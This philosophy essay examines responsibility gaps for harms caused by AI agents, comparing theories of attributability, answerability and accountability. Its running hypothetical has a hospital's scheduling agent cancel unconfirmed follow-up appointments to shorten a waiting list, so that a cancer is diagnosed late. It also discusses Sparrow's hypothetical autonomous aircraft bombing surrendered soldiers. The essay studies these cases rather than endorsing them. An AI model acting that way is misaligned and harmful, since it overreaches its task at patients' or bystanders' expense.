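# Answerability, attributability and blame for harms caused by AI agents

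## How an AI agent's harm could leave no one to blame

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* for harms caused by learning machines, and philosophers and lawyers now apply it to AI agents. Part of the dispute is over what "responsible" means. It can mean that an act supports a judgment of someone's character (attributability), that someone owes reasons for what they did (answerability), or that someone is open to blame (accountability), and philosophers disagree about whether these are separate.

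### AI agents and the clinic case

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, changing records or running other programs, without a person approving each step. Most agents today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it to use. The overseer, who may be inside or outside the organisation, has the job of watching, approving or stopping it.

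Nobody writes out an agent's behaviour in advance. Matthias observed that in an ordinary program, a programmer can read every instruction, find the faulty one and change it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights, and people discover what it will do mostly by giving it test inputs and checking the outputs. These tests cannot cover every situation the system will meet, and a network that has failed to learn something important may still pass all of them.

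More can go wrong with agents because their instructions come from several sources at once. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the standing instructions in the system prompt, the user's request, the model's own output, and anything that comes from tools, other agents and the environment. Testers will not have tried most of the combinations. An agent also works where its maker cannot see it, so a fault may be discovered long after the damage.

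Suppose a hospital (the deployer) runs a scheduling agent built on an AI laboratory's model (the laboratory is the developer), and a clerk (the overseer) watches it. The hospital tells the agent to shorten the waiting list, so the agent cancels follow-up appointments that patients have not confirmed. The list gets shorter, but one of those patients has cancer, and the doctors find it late because of the cancellation. The agent had passed its tests, and no one at the laboratory or the hospital had foreseen that it would do this. These facts leave open whether the developer, deployer or overseer *ought* to have foreseen it.

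### The conditions for blame and the gap argument

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), each is necessary and the two together are enough. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened, which on one common reading means they could have done otherwise. The epistemic condition requires that they had enough knowledge or foresight of it. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) points out that a person who did not know but should have known also meets the epistemic condition.

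Some philosophers, including Matthias, treat knowledge as a part of control, but in the clinic either could be present without the other. The hospital could have switched the agent off on any morning but had no idea that there was a reason to. A clerk who suspected what might happen could still have missed one cancellation in a long log.

Someone who fails a condition on a particular occasion has an excuse. A being that lacks the capacity for moral thought, such as a very young child, is exempt from blame altogether. The gap argument combines an exemption for the machine with excuses for all the people around it:

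1. The patient's late diagnosis calls for someone to be responsible for it.
2. The scheduling agent cannot be responsible for it.
3. No human being had both the control and the foresight that responsibility requires.
4. So no one is responsible for a harm that calls for someone to be.

Few philosophers now defend blaming the AI agent itself. A common reason, given by Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, is that there is no point in holding something responsible if other people's moral reactions cannot affect it mentally or physically, and they cannot affect current systems in either way. Most of the debate is about the humans' responsibility and whether anyone needs to be responsible for the harm.

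### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias began from the rule that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for the results when it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do and so gains control over the machine. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

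No one can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while in use. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings after installation. The system also learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors even if everyone has done their work correctly.

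A supervisor can't always step in either. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others have better information than the person watching. Matthias also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He remarks that nobody would need the program if an expert were on hand to check every result. Similarly, the agent would save the hospital very little if the clerk had to consider every cancellation carefully. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

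The lift example only partly applies to language models. A model's weights usually stay fixed while a customer uses it, so the clinic's agent probably did not teach itself to cancel appointments after the hospital installed it. The point about tests and unfamiliar surroundings still applies. In a footnote, Matthias also argued that statistical foresight does not usefully answer the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That conclusion is hasty, since people often know only the odds of a harm and still take the blame for it.

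### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft does this for bad reasons of its own, not because of a malfunction or confused orders. Sparrow then asked who could be put on trial for the bombing.

If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thought it unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible for targets that the machine really chooses itself. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that shells may land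 off target and is responsible when they do, and Sparrow allowed that the comparison may hold while a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable weapon has.

He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. He concluded, much more restrictively than Matthias, that armies should not deploy weapons of this kind, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

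A scheduling agent that cancels appointments to shorten a list is unpredictable, but it would take a further argument to show that it *chooses* in Sparrow's stronger sense. Without that argument, his reasoning implies that the hospital is about as responsible as the artillery gunner.

Sparrow also defended the claim that someone needs to be responsible, which Matthias had mostly assumed. He argued that killing enemies when no one can be responsible for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Part of this defence applies only to war. A hospital does not set out to harm its patients, so anyone who uses premise 1 outside war has to explain why a patient would have a comparable claim.

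Recent writing on agents restates the point about control in legal terms. Regulators allocate responsibility on the assumption that firms can predict, and so control, the risks they create. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent's unpredictable conduct undermines that assumption, but denies that this leaves regulators helpless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* traces the gap to users, developers and deployers lacking complete control of an agent. But the control condition requires only enough control, not complete control, which surgeons lack over operations and drivers lack over cars.

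### Two ways to deny a gap

A responsibility gap requires both that nobody is responsible for a harm and that somebody needs to be, so a critic can dispute either condition. Some harms meet only the first. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) notes that no party to the debate would expect to hold anyone morally responsible when a storm destroys a house although everyone took all reasonable precautions. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, society absorbs the cost, and Matthias treats the loss as an ordinary accident.

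A critic can argue that someone is responsible after all. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give the example of a drunk driver who has lost proper control by the time of the crash but could have prevented it while still sober. Lauwaert and Oimann use a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible and drives anyway. In the clinic, this critic would look to the person who earlier gave the agent a bare target and the power to cancel appointments.

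A critic can accept that no one is responsible but deny that anyone needs to be. For example, a sober, careful driver who is dazzled by the sun can injure someone without being to blame. Perhaps the late diagnosis is a similar misfortune, even if the family wants someone to blame.

Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva discusses, proposed that there is a responsibility gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. A receptionist who cancelled follow-ups to make the list look shorter would very likely be to blame, so the clinic case meets this condition. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a machine without moral understanding is closer to a young child than to an adult, and nobody blames young children. Both comparisons concern the one who did the harm and leave out what the patient can claim, which may not depend on whether a person or a program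 cancelled the appointment.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think the idea of a gap contradicts itself, because it holds both that blame is fitting and that nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, but nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So if it is impossible to blame anyone, blame is not fitting. This argument works well against a gap defined that way. It works less well against the weaker idea that the harm *seems* to call for blaming someone, which is close to Da Silva's account of a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that robust intuitions call for and the amount that the leading theories can assign. A critic of that account still has to show whether the intuitions or the theories should be revised.

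### The problem of many hands

A responsibility gap can look like the older problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described that problem in 1980: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed in several respects. In Lauwaert and Oimann's view, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, and to what extent. In a responsibility gap, we could know everything that everyone did and still find no one responsible.

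The distinction is less clear than this suggests. Da Silva reports that Philip Pettit sees a gap in the same ferry case because the courts failed to identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault, even though the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy. Small shares of responsibility may add up to less than seems appropriate for the deaths. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the AI version of the gap is not new and reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups.

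The clinic case is a problem of many hands if the laboratory's documentation was thin, the hospital set its target without considering follow-ups and the clerk skimmed the log, because each of them is then at fault. The gap argument is about the version in which each did everything that one could reasonably expect.

The premises of both versions use "responsible" as if it had one meaning, although Matthias's opening paragraph gives it two. A responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or is rightly the object of resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. Matthias then argues about both senses and legal liability at once. Sparrow rules out the machine as the responsible party because no one could punish it, yet he thinks the relatives of the dead can claim an answer.

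## Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers who separate the meanings of "responsible" usually start from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963). The standard question about free will at the time was whether anyone can deserve blame if earlier causes settle everything people do. Strawson approached it by looking first at what people feel when others help or hurt them.

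### Strawson on resentment

If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show one another. These attitudes depend on a demand that others treat us with some good will. People also make this demand on behalf of strangers, and they make it of themselves. In the clinic case, the late diagnosis could make the patient feel resentment, a newspaper reader feel indignation and the clerk feel guilt.

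Excuses such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" show that the person met the demand after all. An exemption such as "he's only a child" suggests that it makes little sense to address the demand to him. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. You can fight or negotiate with someone you see this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him. Hospital staff would be taking the objective attitude to the scheduling agent if they changed its settings without reproaching it.

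Strawson admitted that he was using "crude dichotomies", and people often react to someone in both ways at once. David Shoemaker's *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (2018) quotes Gary Watson's remark that a psychotic can be hostile and a sociopath indifferent. Such people seem to show some sort of bad will, even though Strawson's account exempts them from resentment. The account also leaves unclear what a "will" is. Readers have taken it to mean a person's character, judgment or regard for others, and Shoemaker built a theory on all three.

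### Watson's two faces and Scanlon's alternative

Watson's essay "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) answered Susan Wolf's criticism of theories on which people are responsible for whatever expresses their "real self", roughly the values they act on and endorse. Wolf's example was JoJo, the son of an evil dictator, who grows up to imprison and torture his subjects as his father did and is happy to be that sort of person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that he was doing wrong. She concluded that tracing an act to someone's real self gives only a superficial kind of responsibility.

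Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than this, but denied that the first part is superficial. JoJo is responsible in the sense of attributability because his cruelty reveals what he values, and we can judge him for it. Accountability involves making demands of one another and responding adversely to those who fail to meet them. Adverse treatment has to be fair to the person who receives it, a requirement that judgments of character do not raise. The Fourth Heaven's *Graduate 108* (2008), a graduate student's notes on the essay, quotes Watson's principle that sanctions are unfair unless people have "a reasonable opportunity to avoid" them.

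So for Watson, blame requires control because it can leave the person blamed worse off. Attributability requires control only where a lack of it shows that the conduct was not really the person's own, as with hypnosis. The third premise of the gap argument rests on a lack of control and foresight. If Watson is right, applying that premise to judgments of character requires a further reason.

Watson's explanation of blame is less convincing. The Fourth Heaven points out that we blame the dead, who cannot suffer from it. His principle is more plausible as a rule about punishing people, or blaming them to their faces, than as an account of blame in general.

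T. M. Scanlon did not divide responsibility in this way in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). For him, moral appraisal concerns attitudes that depend on a person's judgments about reasons. Angela Smith, who developed a view of this kind, uses height as a contrast in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012). Nobody can sensibly ask you to justify being short, even if someone could explain why you are. Scanlon also thought that when an act reflects a person's judgments, that is enough to open the person to blame. On this view, a terrible upbringing is no excuse, and JoJo is to blame for his cruelty.

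Neil Levy and others object that this makes blame too much like a low opinion of someone. Scanlon later moved away from parts of the view. Smith notes that Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) gives more weight to what an act means for a relationship and less to an implied demand for justification. But Scanlon's earlier connection between responsibility and justification led to the idea of answerability as a separate kind of responsibility.

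### Shoemaker's three kinds

Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that Scanlon's theory conflates attributability with answerability and ignores the importance of accountability. Smith's reply, which has the same main title, describes Shoemaker's examples. In one, a serial killer's mother may be unable to stop caring about him although she judges him to be worthless. Her love reveals something about her, but Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to ask her to justify it, because it does not rest on reasons. On his view, the love is attributable to her, but she is not answerable for it.

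Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple. In one, Martha drops hints about what she would like for their anniversary, and every year George misses them and buys carnations, her least favourite flowers. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In the other, she finds out that George has been having several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations and accountable for the affairs. Smith thinks the affairs are simply a more serious failure, and that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility.

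The 2011 article explained accountability as openness to sanctions. Shoemaker's book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) starts from emotions instead. Each emotion he uses combines a feeling, an appraisal and a tendency to act. It fits its target when the appraisal is correct, as fear fits something dangerous. He argues that three families of emotion each appraise a different quality in people, so each corresponds to a different kind of responsibility.

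| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the emotions appraise | Quality of character | Quality of judgment | Quality of regard for others |
| Paired emotions | Admiration and disdain | Pride and regret | Gratitude and anger |
| What one of the pair prompts | Admiration: imitating the person | Regret: changing how one decides | Anger: demanding that the other person acknowledge a slight |
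| Capacity required | Cares and commitments | Weighing reasons for and against | Empathy |

In this theory, cares are emotional dispositions, and commitments are views about what is worthwhile. Together they make up a person's character, or "deep self". Animals and very young children may not have a character in this sense. Even an adult with such a character may do something purely compulsive that does not express it.

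People feel pride and regret about their own decisions, while others express the same appraisals as approval, disapproval or disappointment. A manager at the hospital might regret the target she set, and a colleague might disapprove of it.

The anger Shoemaker has in mind responds to a slight, which need not be a moral wrong. An angry person wants whoever slighted her to appreciate what he did to her. He can do that only if he can take up her point of view or feel something of what she feels, so accountability requires empathy and not just the ability to pay a fine.

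### Why this rather than not this?

A person can act for a reason and still not be answerable in Shoemaker's sense. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that an answerable person can reasonably be asked "Why did you F instead of not-F?", where F stands for any action. Someone who can see only the considerations in favour of F can report them, but she cannot say why they outweighed the considerations against it, because she could see none. Her judgment was not better or worse than another she might have made on the same reasons. She lacks what Shoemaker calls "instead of" reasons.

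Suppose a hospital manager defends her instruction to the agent by saying that long waits harm patients. This is a good reason to shorten the waiting list, but it does not explain why she made the length of the list the target rather than one that protected follow-up appointments, or why she let the agent cancel appointments rather than suggest cancellations to the clerk. If she replies that the clerk already had too much to check, others can begin to judge whether she decided well.

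The manager can be asked to answer for what she did if she was capable of recognising the reasons against it, an ability that philosophers call normative competence. She need not have thought about the alternatives at the time. If she had the ability, "it never crossed my mind" is an answer, though possibly a bad one. A person without it would be exempt from having to answer.

Regret depends on the same ability. As Talbert explains Shoemaker's point, a person who feels regret looks back at an option they didn't take, and this makes sense only if they could have seen a reason to take it.

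### The argument from mixed reactions

Shoemaker's main evidence for three kinds of responsibility is that we have mixed reactions to some people. A woman in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may no longer be able to make good decisions about her future but may still be kind. Her family can admire her kindness without expecting her to answer for her decisions. A theory with a single test for responsibility has to count her as either fully responsible or not responsible at all, which implies that some of the family's reactions are mistaken. If there are three tests, she can pass one and fail another, and the mixed reaction is correct.

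This is an argument to the best explanation. It assumes that the reactions are mostly trustworthy, and its strength depends on how well other theories can explain them. Responsibility might instead be a single thing that comes in degrees, and the woman might have a little of it. To rule this out, Shoemaker needs one group of people who are open to one response but not another, and a second group for whom the reverse is true, because no single scale could produce that pattern. He claims to find it by comparing psychopathy with mild intellectual disability.

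Psychopathy is a personality condition marked by superficial charm, lying, manipulation and a profound lack of empathy, remorse or guilt. Shoemaker argues that people with psychopathy have cares and commitments, so disdain for their cruelty can be fitting. He thinks they can also make certain evaluative judgments and are answerable for those. But they lack the empathy to grasp what an angry victim wants them to acknowledge, so he concludes that they are not accountable.

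Shoemaker makes nearly the reverse claim about many adults with mild intellectual disability. He argues that they have cares and commitments and can empathise with others, but that their ability to judge between reasons is impaired. Suppose a woman with such a disability says something that humiliates a friend. Shoemaker thinks the friend's anger may be entirely fitting, because the woman can understand how the friend feels, even though it may not be fitting to criticise her for poor moral judgment. On this account, she is accountable for the remark without being answerable for it.

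The psychopathy case supports Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability less than it first seems to. Talbert reports that, for Shoemaker, psychopaths are not open to disapproval even when they judge that other people's interests give them no reasons, because they have serious trouble seeing those interests as reasons. So when they harm other people, which is where responsibility matters most, they may be neither answerable nor accountable. Shoemaker's claim about some autistic people, whom he describes as high-functioning, supports the distinction better, because he argues that they can compare reasons but have impaired empathy.

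Attributability also remains in both groups, so the comparison cannot show that someone could be answerable or accountable without it. To argue for that, Shoemaker turns to particular acts. A person may slight a friend on a whim that reveals nothing about her character, and the friend's anger is still fitting. This example shows at most that a single *act* can be open to anger without being attributable, since the person who acted on the whim still has a character.

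The other case has a difficulty too. Shoemaker counts as empathy both feeling what another person feels and coming to see facts about her point of view as possible reasons. If the woman sees her friend's humiliation as a reason not to have spoken, she seems to have the kind of reason that answerability requires. Shoemaker holds that regard for others is fundamentally a way of perceiving them, which does not depend on evaluative judgment. On this view, the woman may feel her friend's hurt without being able to weigh it against anything. The independence of answerability and accountability then depends on how sharply one can separate perceiving a reason from weighing it.

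Talbert's main doubt about Shoemaker's theory concerns anger. We are angry with dead people, and with committed torturers and slave-owners who will never acknowledge what they did. Shoemaker could reply that a torturer retains a dormant capacity for empathy, but he could not say this of the dead. Talbert suggests that one kind or aspect of anger responds to unjustified cruelty whether or not the cruel person could ever understand. If so, this anger fits the psychopath too, and he is open to more blame than Shoemaker's theory allows.

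The facts about these groups are also in dispute. Shoemaker had argued elsewhere that psychopaths lack criminal responsibility because their emotional deficiency makes them insensitive to moral reasons. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replied that the argument either relies on ambiguous terms or conflicts with the empirical evidence. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* also points out that psychopathy is a continuum with a conventional threshold for diagnosis, so a verdict on all psychopaths is likely to be wrong about some.

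Such verdicts can also do harm. In a later chapter, *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, Shoemaker argues that exempting people from accountability seems to be objectionable discrimination, because it excludes them from relationships that provide important human goods.

The people who build, deploy and oversee AI agents are mostly ordinary adults with all three capacities. For them, whether the capacities can occur separately matters less than whether a single decision can be open to one kind of response and not another. The case of George's carnations is more relevant to this question than either of the marginal groups, and Smith sees only one kind of responsibility in it.

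### The same words in engineering and policy

Engineers and policymakers use "attributable" and "accountable" in other senses. In engineering, an action is often attributable if the records trace it to a particular user, program or account. The hospital's log may attribute the cancellation to the scheduling agent in this sense, but that is not evidence about anyone's character. Such tracing establishes at most what philosophers call causal responsibility. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She may not be to blame for the explosion, even though she caused it.

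Writing on responsibility gaps uses "attribute" in another sense. When Da Silva describes how much responsibility a theory can "attribute" to people, he means how much responsibility of any kind it can assign to them.

"Accountable" is more ambiguous. In policy it often means obliged to give an account, for example by explaining a decision to a regulator or the public, which is closer to Shoemaker's answerability. Da Silva reports that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) describe a "public accountability gap", in which people cannot get reasons for what was done. In Shoemaker's terms this is a gap in answerability, while their "culpability gap" is nearer to a gap in accountability. Da Silva adds that rules requiring explainable AI might reduce the public accountability gap but leave the culpability gap in place. If the hospital promised "full accountability" after the late diagnosis, it might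 mean that it would publish its reasons, while the family expected someone to take the blame.

Philosophers do not use "answerability" consistently either. Smith and Pamela Hieronymi use it for a view like Scanlon's, on which there are no separate kinds of responsibility. Derk Pereboom uses it for a form of responsibility that people could still have even if nobody ever deserved blame. Calling someone "answerable" for an AI agent's conduct may therefore imply that the person is open to blame, or may be a way to avoid implying it.

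### Three questions for the hospital

In the clinic case, attributability concerns what the managers' instruction shows they care about. One badly chosen target is weak evidence that they put figures ahead of patients. If they had twice before improved the hospital's figures by dropping patients from a list, the instruction would look like part of a pattern, and disdain for them would be easier to justify.

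Answerability concerns their judgment. A colleague can ask why they gave the agent a bare target and the power to cancel rather than a narrower task, even if their character is excellent. They may have a good answer, for example that patients were coming to harm on the waiting list and every alternative they knew of would have taken months to set up.

Accountability concerns how seriously the managers took the patients. Suppose they had worried about follow-ups, asked the laboratory about them and accepted an assurance that turned out to be wrong. The patient might criticize their judgment and think they should have tested the agent for longer, but it would be harder for her to say that they had slighted her. Suppose instead that a manager had said that patients who don't confirm their appointments aren't worth a phone call. Her anger at that manager would then be fitting, even though the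 agent, the cancellation and the delay were the same.

She may be angry with the hospital itself rather than with any one manager. A hospital has policies and can give reasons for them, and over time its policies may show something like a character. But it does not feel anything for its patients, even if its staff do. If accountability requires empathy, it is easier to see how a hospital could be answerable for the delay than how it could be accountable.

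## The objection that there is only one kind of responsibility

Angela Smith thinks the only question of moral responsibility in the clinic case is whether it makes sense to ask the managers to justify what they did. On her view, their character, judgment and regard for patients matter only to how well they can answer. If she is right, the hospital cannot offer the patient answers as an alternative to blame.

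### The rational relations view

On Smith's rational relations view, a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to her evaluative judgments, her judgments about what matters and what counts as a reason for what. Where that connection exists, it makes sense to ask her for a justification. She need not have thought about her reasons at the time, and there may be nobody in a position to ask.

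"Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation. An explanation can mention something good without being a justification. In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) imagines asking someone in a sneezing fit why she keeps sneezing. She replies that sneezing evolved to keep out germs. That is a real benefit, but it was not her reason for sneezing. In the clinic, the agent's target and its power to cancel are part of the explanation for why the follow-ups disappeared. Someone who asks a manager "Why did you set that target?" is requesting a justification.

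The condition covers much more than deliberate choices. In *Control, responsibility, and moral assessment* (2008), Smith points out that people often say things like "How could you have forgotten our anniversary?" She argues that what we notice and forget usually reflects what we think is important. Neil Levy had objected that a person who forgets a friend's birthday is responsible only if she failed to do something that would have made remembering more likely. Smith answers that the person may have forgotten to do that too, and asks where the regress ends.

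On this view, the clerk could be answerable for overlooking a cancellation even though he never decided to overlook it, but only if the lapse shows what he took to be important. If he missed one line among thousands at the end of a long shift, the lapse may show only that he was tired.

People are answerable for harmless and admirable acts as well as bad ones, so calling someone answerable does not in itself find fault with her. Smith claims that an answerable person is open to moral criticism *if* what she did violates a moral norm.

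### Irrational fear and a mother's love

Besides the serial killer's mother, Shoemaker's examples of attributability without answerability include a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes they are not dangerous. Shoemaker argues that we hold the man responsible for being irrational, yet he cannot justify his irrationality because he sees no reason to hold conflicting attitudes. So the irrationality is attributable to him, but he is not answerable for it.

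Smith replies that there is nothing here to answer for beyond the fear and the belief. Each reflects a judgment about spiders, the man is answerable for both, and his irrationality consists in having both at once. She compares a racist who despises people of another race and refuses to hire them. Once we know that he is responsible for the contempt and the refusals, it makes little sense to ask whether he is also responsible for his racism. The comparison is not exact, as Smith admits in a footnote. Contempt is objectionable by itself, whereas neither the fear nor the belief need be. She suggests that one of the two must be mistaken, and that the man is answerable for that one. (She does not hold people responsible for genuine phobias.)

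Hubbs defends Smith by questioning Shoemaker's assumption that it makes sense to demand reasons from people only if, as they are, they could supply some. Hubbs argues that someone can be answerable without having an answer. He takes the idea from G. E. M. Anscombe, who observed that the question "Why?" can be appropriate even when the answer is that there is no answer. A man who knows that the evidence does not support his racist attitudes cannot justify them, but we can still ask him to, and criticise him because he can't. Hubbs seems to be right, since otherwise a hospital manager could avoid having to answer for a decision by making it for no reason.

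The mother who still loves her murderous son is a harder case. Smith thinks she does have reasons for her love, and that they lie in the life she has shared with him. If she had given him up for adoption at birth and never seen him again, she would presumably not feel this love. Shoemaker had already considered this reply, and thought that such a history probably explains the love without justifying it, or plays no part in most cases of caring.

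The adoption example does not refute him, because it shows only that the mother's love depends on her history with her son. A person's height also depends on history, including childhood diet. Smith's better evidence is that people usually have something to say when asked to defend their deepest attachments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often make up such justifications afterwards. Smith replies that a quick, unreflective reaction may still contain a judgment, even if the person is unaware of it.

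She concedes that she knows of no way to show that all emotional commitments rest on evaluative judgments, or that some do not, and she concludes that examples cannot settle the disagreement.

### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

Smith therefore asks whether attributability without answerability would be a kind of *responsibility* at all. In 2011 Shoemaker counted a feature of a person as attributable if it is central to what moves her and helps to explain her motives and attitudes in moral life. Obsessive-compulsive disorder meets this test in a woman who cannot leave the house because she fears contamination. Other people also take her condition into account when they decide how to deal with her, which Shoemaker had offered as a sign that a judgment of character is deep. Yet most of us do not think she is responsible for the condition, and we do not call her a coward for staying indoors.

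Smith also gives an example in which someone calls Joe a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital after an accident, then takes the remark back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Smith infers that words such as "coward" and "disloyal" presuppose that the person is answerable. If so, these apparently separate judgments of character are criticisms of how the person weighs reasons.

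Shoemaker's later theory is a partial reply, since it does not count pure compulsions as attributable. But Talbert reports that Shoemaker treats some compulsive disorders differently. People with scrupulosity, an obsession with moral matters, may identify with their obsessions, and Shoemaker allows that these obsessions can reflect on their character.

Smith has a similar difficulty. The woman who fears contamination appears to judge that going out is dangerous, and on the rational relations view that should make her answerable for staying in. Smith calls this a serious concern, but says only that she would try to show that such disorders lack the right connection between judgment and attitude. Neither theory can use the example against the other without an account of when a judgment or a care is really the person's own.

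### George's carnations again

Smith also rejects the boundary between answerability and accountability. In Shoemaker's two stories, Martha is disappointed when George gives her carnations for their anniversary, and so furious about his affairs that she reaches for a golf club. Smith thinks George is answerable in both stories because his conduct in each reflects what he values. The carnations show that he gives little weight to his wife's tastes or to the anniversary, and the affairs show that he flouts the most basic demands of a marriage. The affairs are far worse, which is enough to explain Martha's stronger reaction.

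In her 2008 article, Smith distinguishes the *depth* of a criticism from its *significance*. Depth depends on whether it makes sense to ask the person for a justification. Significance depends on which standards the person failed to meet and why others care about them. She holds that a person is just as deeply responsible for an imprudent act as for an evil one. In these terms, the two criticisms of George are equally deep but differ greatly in significance.

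Smith then changes the first story. Martha becomes so exasperated that she gives George a tiepin every year to see how he likes it, or bursts out that she doesn't like carnations. Now she seems to be holding him accountable. But neither George nor his conduct has changed, so Smith asks how Martha's reaction could give him a different kind of responsibility.

This objection is strong against Shoemaker's 2011 account, which explained accountability partly through sanctions. It is weaker against the later, emotion-based theory he defends in *Responsibility* (2020). On that theory, Martha's outburst changes nothing about George and is fitting only if the carnations showed poor regard for her all along.

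The husband in Shoemaker's example, who ignores his wife's hints about presents for years, probably shows a lack of regard for her as well as poor judgment. A better example would be a husband who listens, takes trouble over the present and still chooses badly. It would be fitting to be disappointed in him but not angry, as with the manager who relied on the laboratory's mistaken assurance.

Smith could accept all of this. She would say that the careful manager is answerable for one sort of failing and a callous manager for another, worse sort. The two philosophers would then agree about what each manager did and how people should react, and differ only in how many kinds of responsibility they count. Shoemaker denies that the dispute is only about words. He argues that a theory with only one kind may wrongly exclude people with disorders and disabilities who are responsible in some ways but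 not in others. That concern has less force for hospital managers and engineers, whom nobody proposes to exclude.

Talbert's point about anger at the dead and at unrepentant torturers affects both theories. If blaming anger need not seek a reply, accountability no longer requires a special capacity for empathy, so it is easier to treat accountability as a form of answerability. But Smith holds that blame always contains at least an implicit demand for justification, and a dead person cannot respond to one. Her best defence is that the demand must make sense given what the person did, even if that person can no longer meet it.

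### Why three kinds, and why answerability?

In *Shoemaker on Sentiments and Quality of Will* (2019), Christopher Bennett agrees with Shoemaker that responsibility takes several forms, but doubts that the emotions show there are exactly three. He says Shoemaker treats the relevant emotions as universal and only partly under the control of reason. Bennett thinks this claim about human psychology needs rigorous psychological evidence, and he finds Shoemaker's evidence from reactions to particular cases anecdotal.

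Bennett also sketches, without endorsing it, a rival view that Shoemaker's cases do not rule out. On this view, a person incurs guilt simply by intentionally doing something forbidden, whatever her attitude. Suppose a father is arguing with his daughter, sees an alarming email about his work and tells her to get the hell out. The outburst is out of character and reveals no lasting lack of regard for her, but she had a right that he never treat her like that. Shoemaker could reply that the father did show disregard for a moment. Bennett asks whether that fleeting attitude or the violation of his daughter's right explains the father's responsibility.

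Bennett thinks the better argument for attending to people's attitudes is ethical, because doing so is part of a valuable way of living together as equals. An ethical argument could also bear on how many kinds of responsibility there are. Smith means her account to describe the moral practices we have, and she admits that Shoemaker might say these practices *should* recognise three kinds even if they do not. She is sceptical because she thinks our present responses fit together well around answerability. But hospitals and regulators still have to decide how to respond to harms involving AI agents, and they could have good reasons to separate two responses that people ordinarily treat as one.

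In *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, Michael Zimmerman (2016) doubts that responsibility is answerability. On the answerability view, one person is responsible to another for something when the other can appropriately call on her to defend or justify it. Zimmerman objects that someone who destroys a local habitat acts wrongly, but may not owe it to any other person to refrain. It is also rarely appropriate to make someone answer for a good deed, although she can be responsible for it and deserve praise. Smith had suggested that praise acknowledges that a person has done more than morality demands. Zimmerman replies that this confuses what morality demands of her with another person's demand that she explain herself.

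Both objections rely on the word "appropriate". Smith often requires only that the question be intelligible, as in *Deep Responsibility*, which extends her account to nonmoral responses. Asking a donor why she gave her money to one hospital and not another is intelligible even if nobody has a complaint against her.

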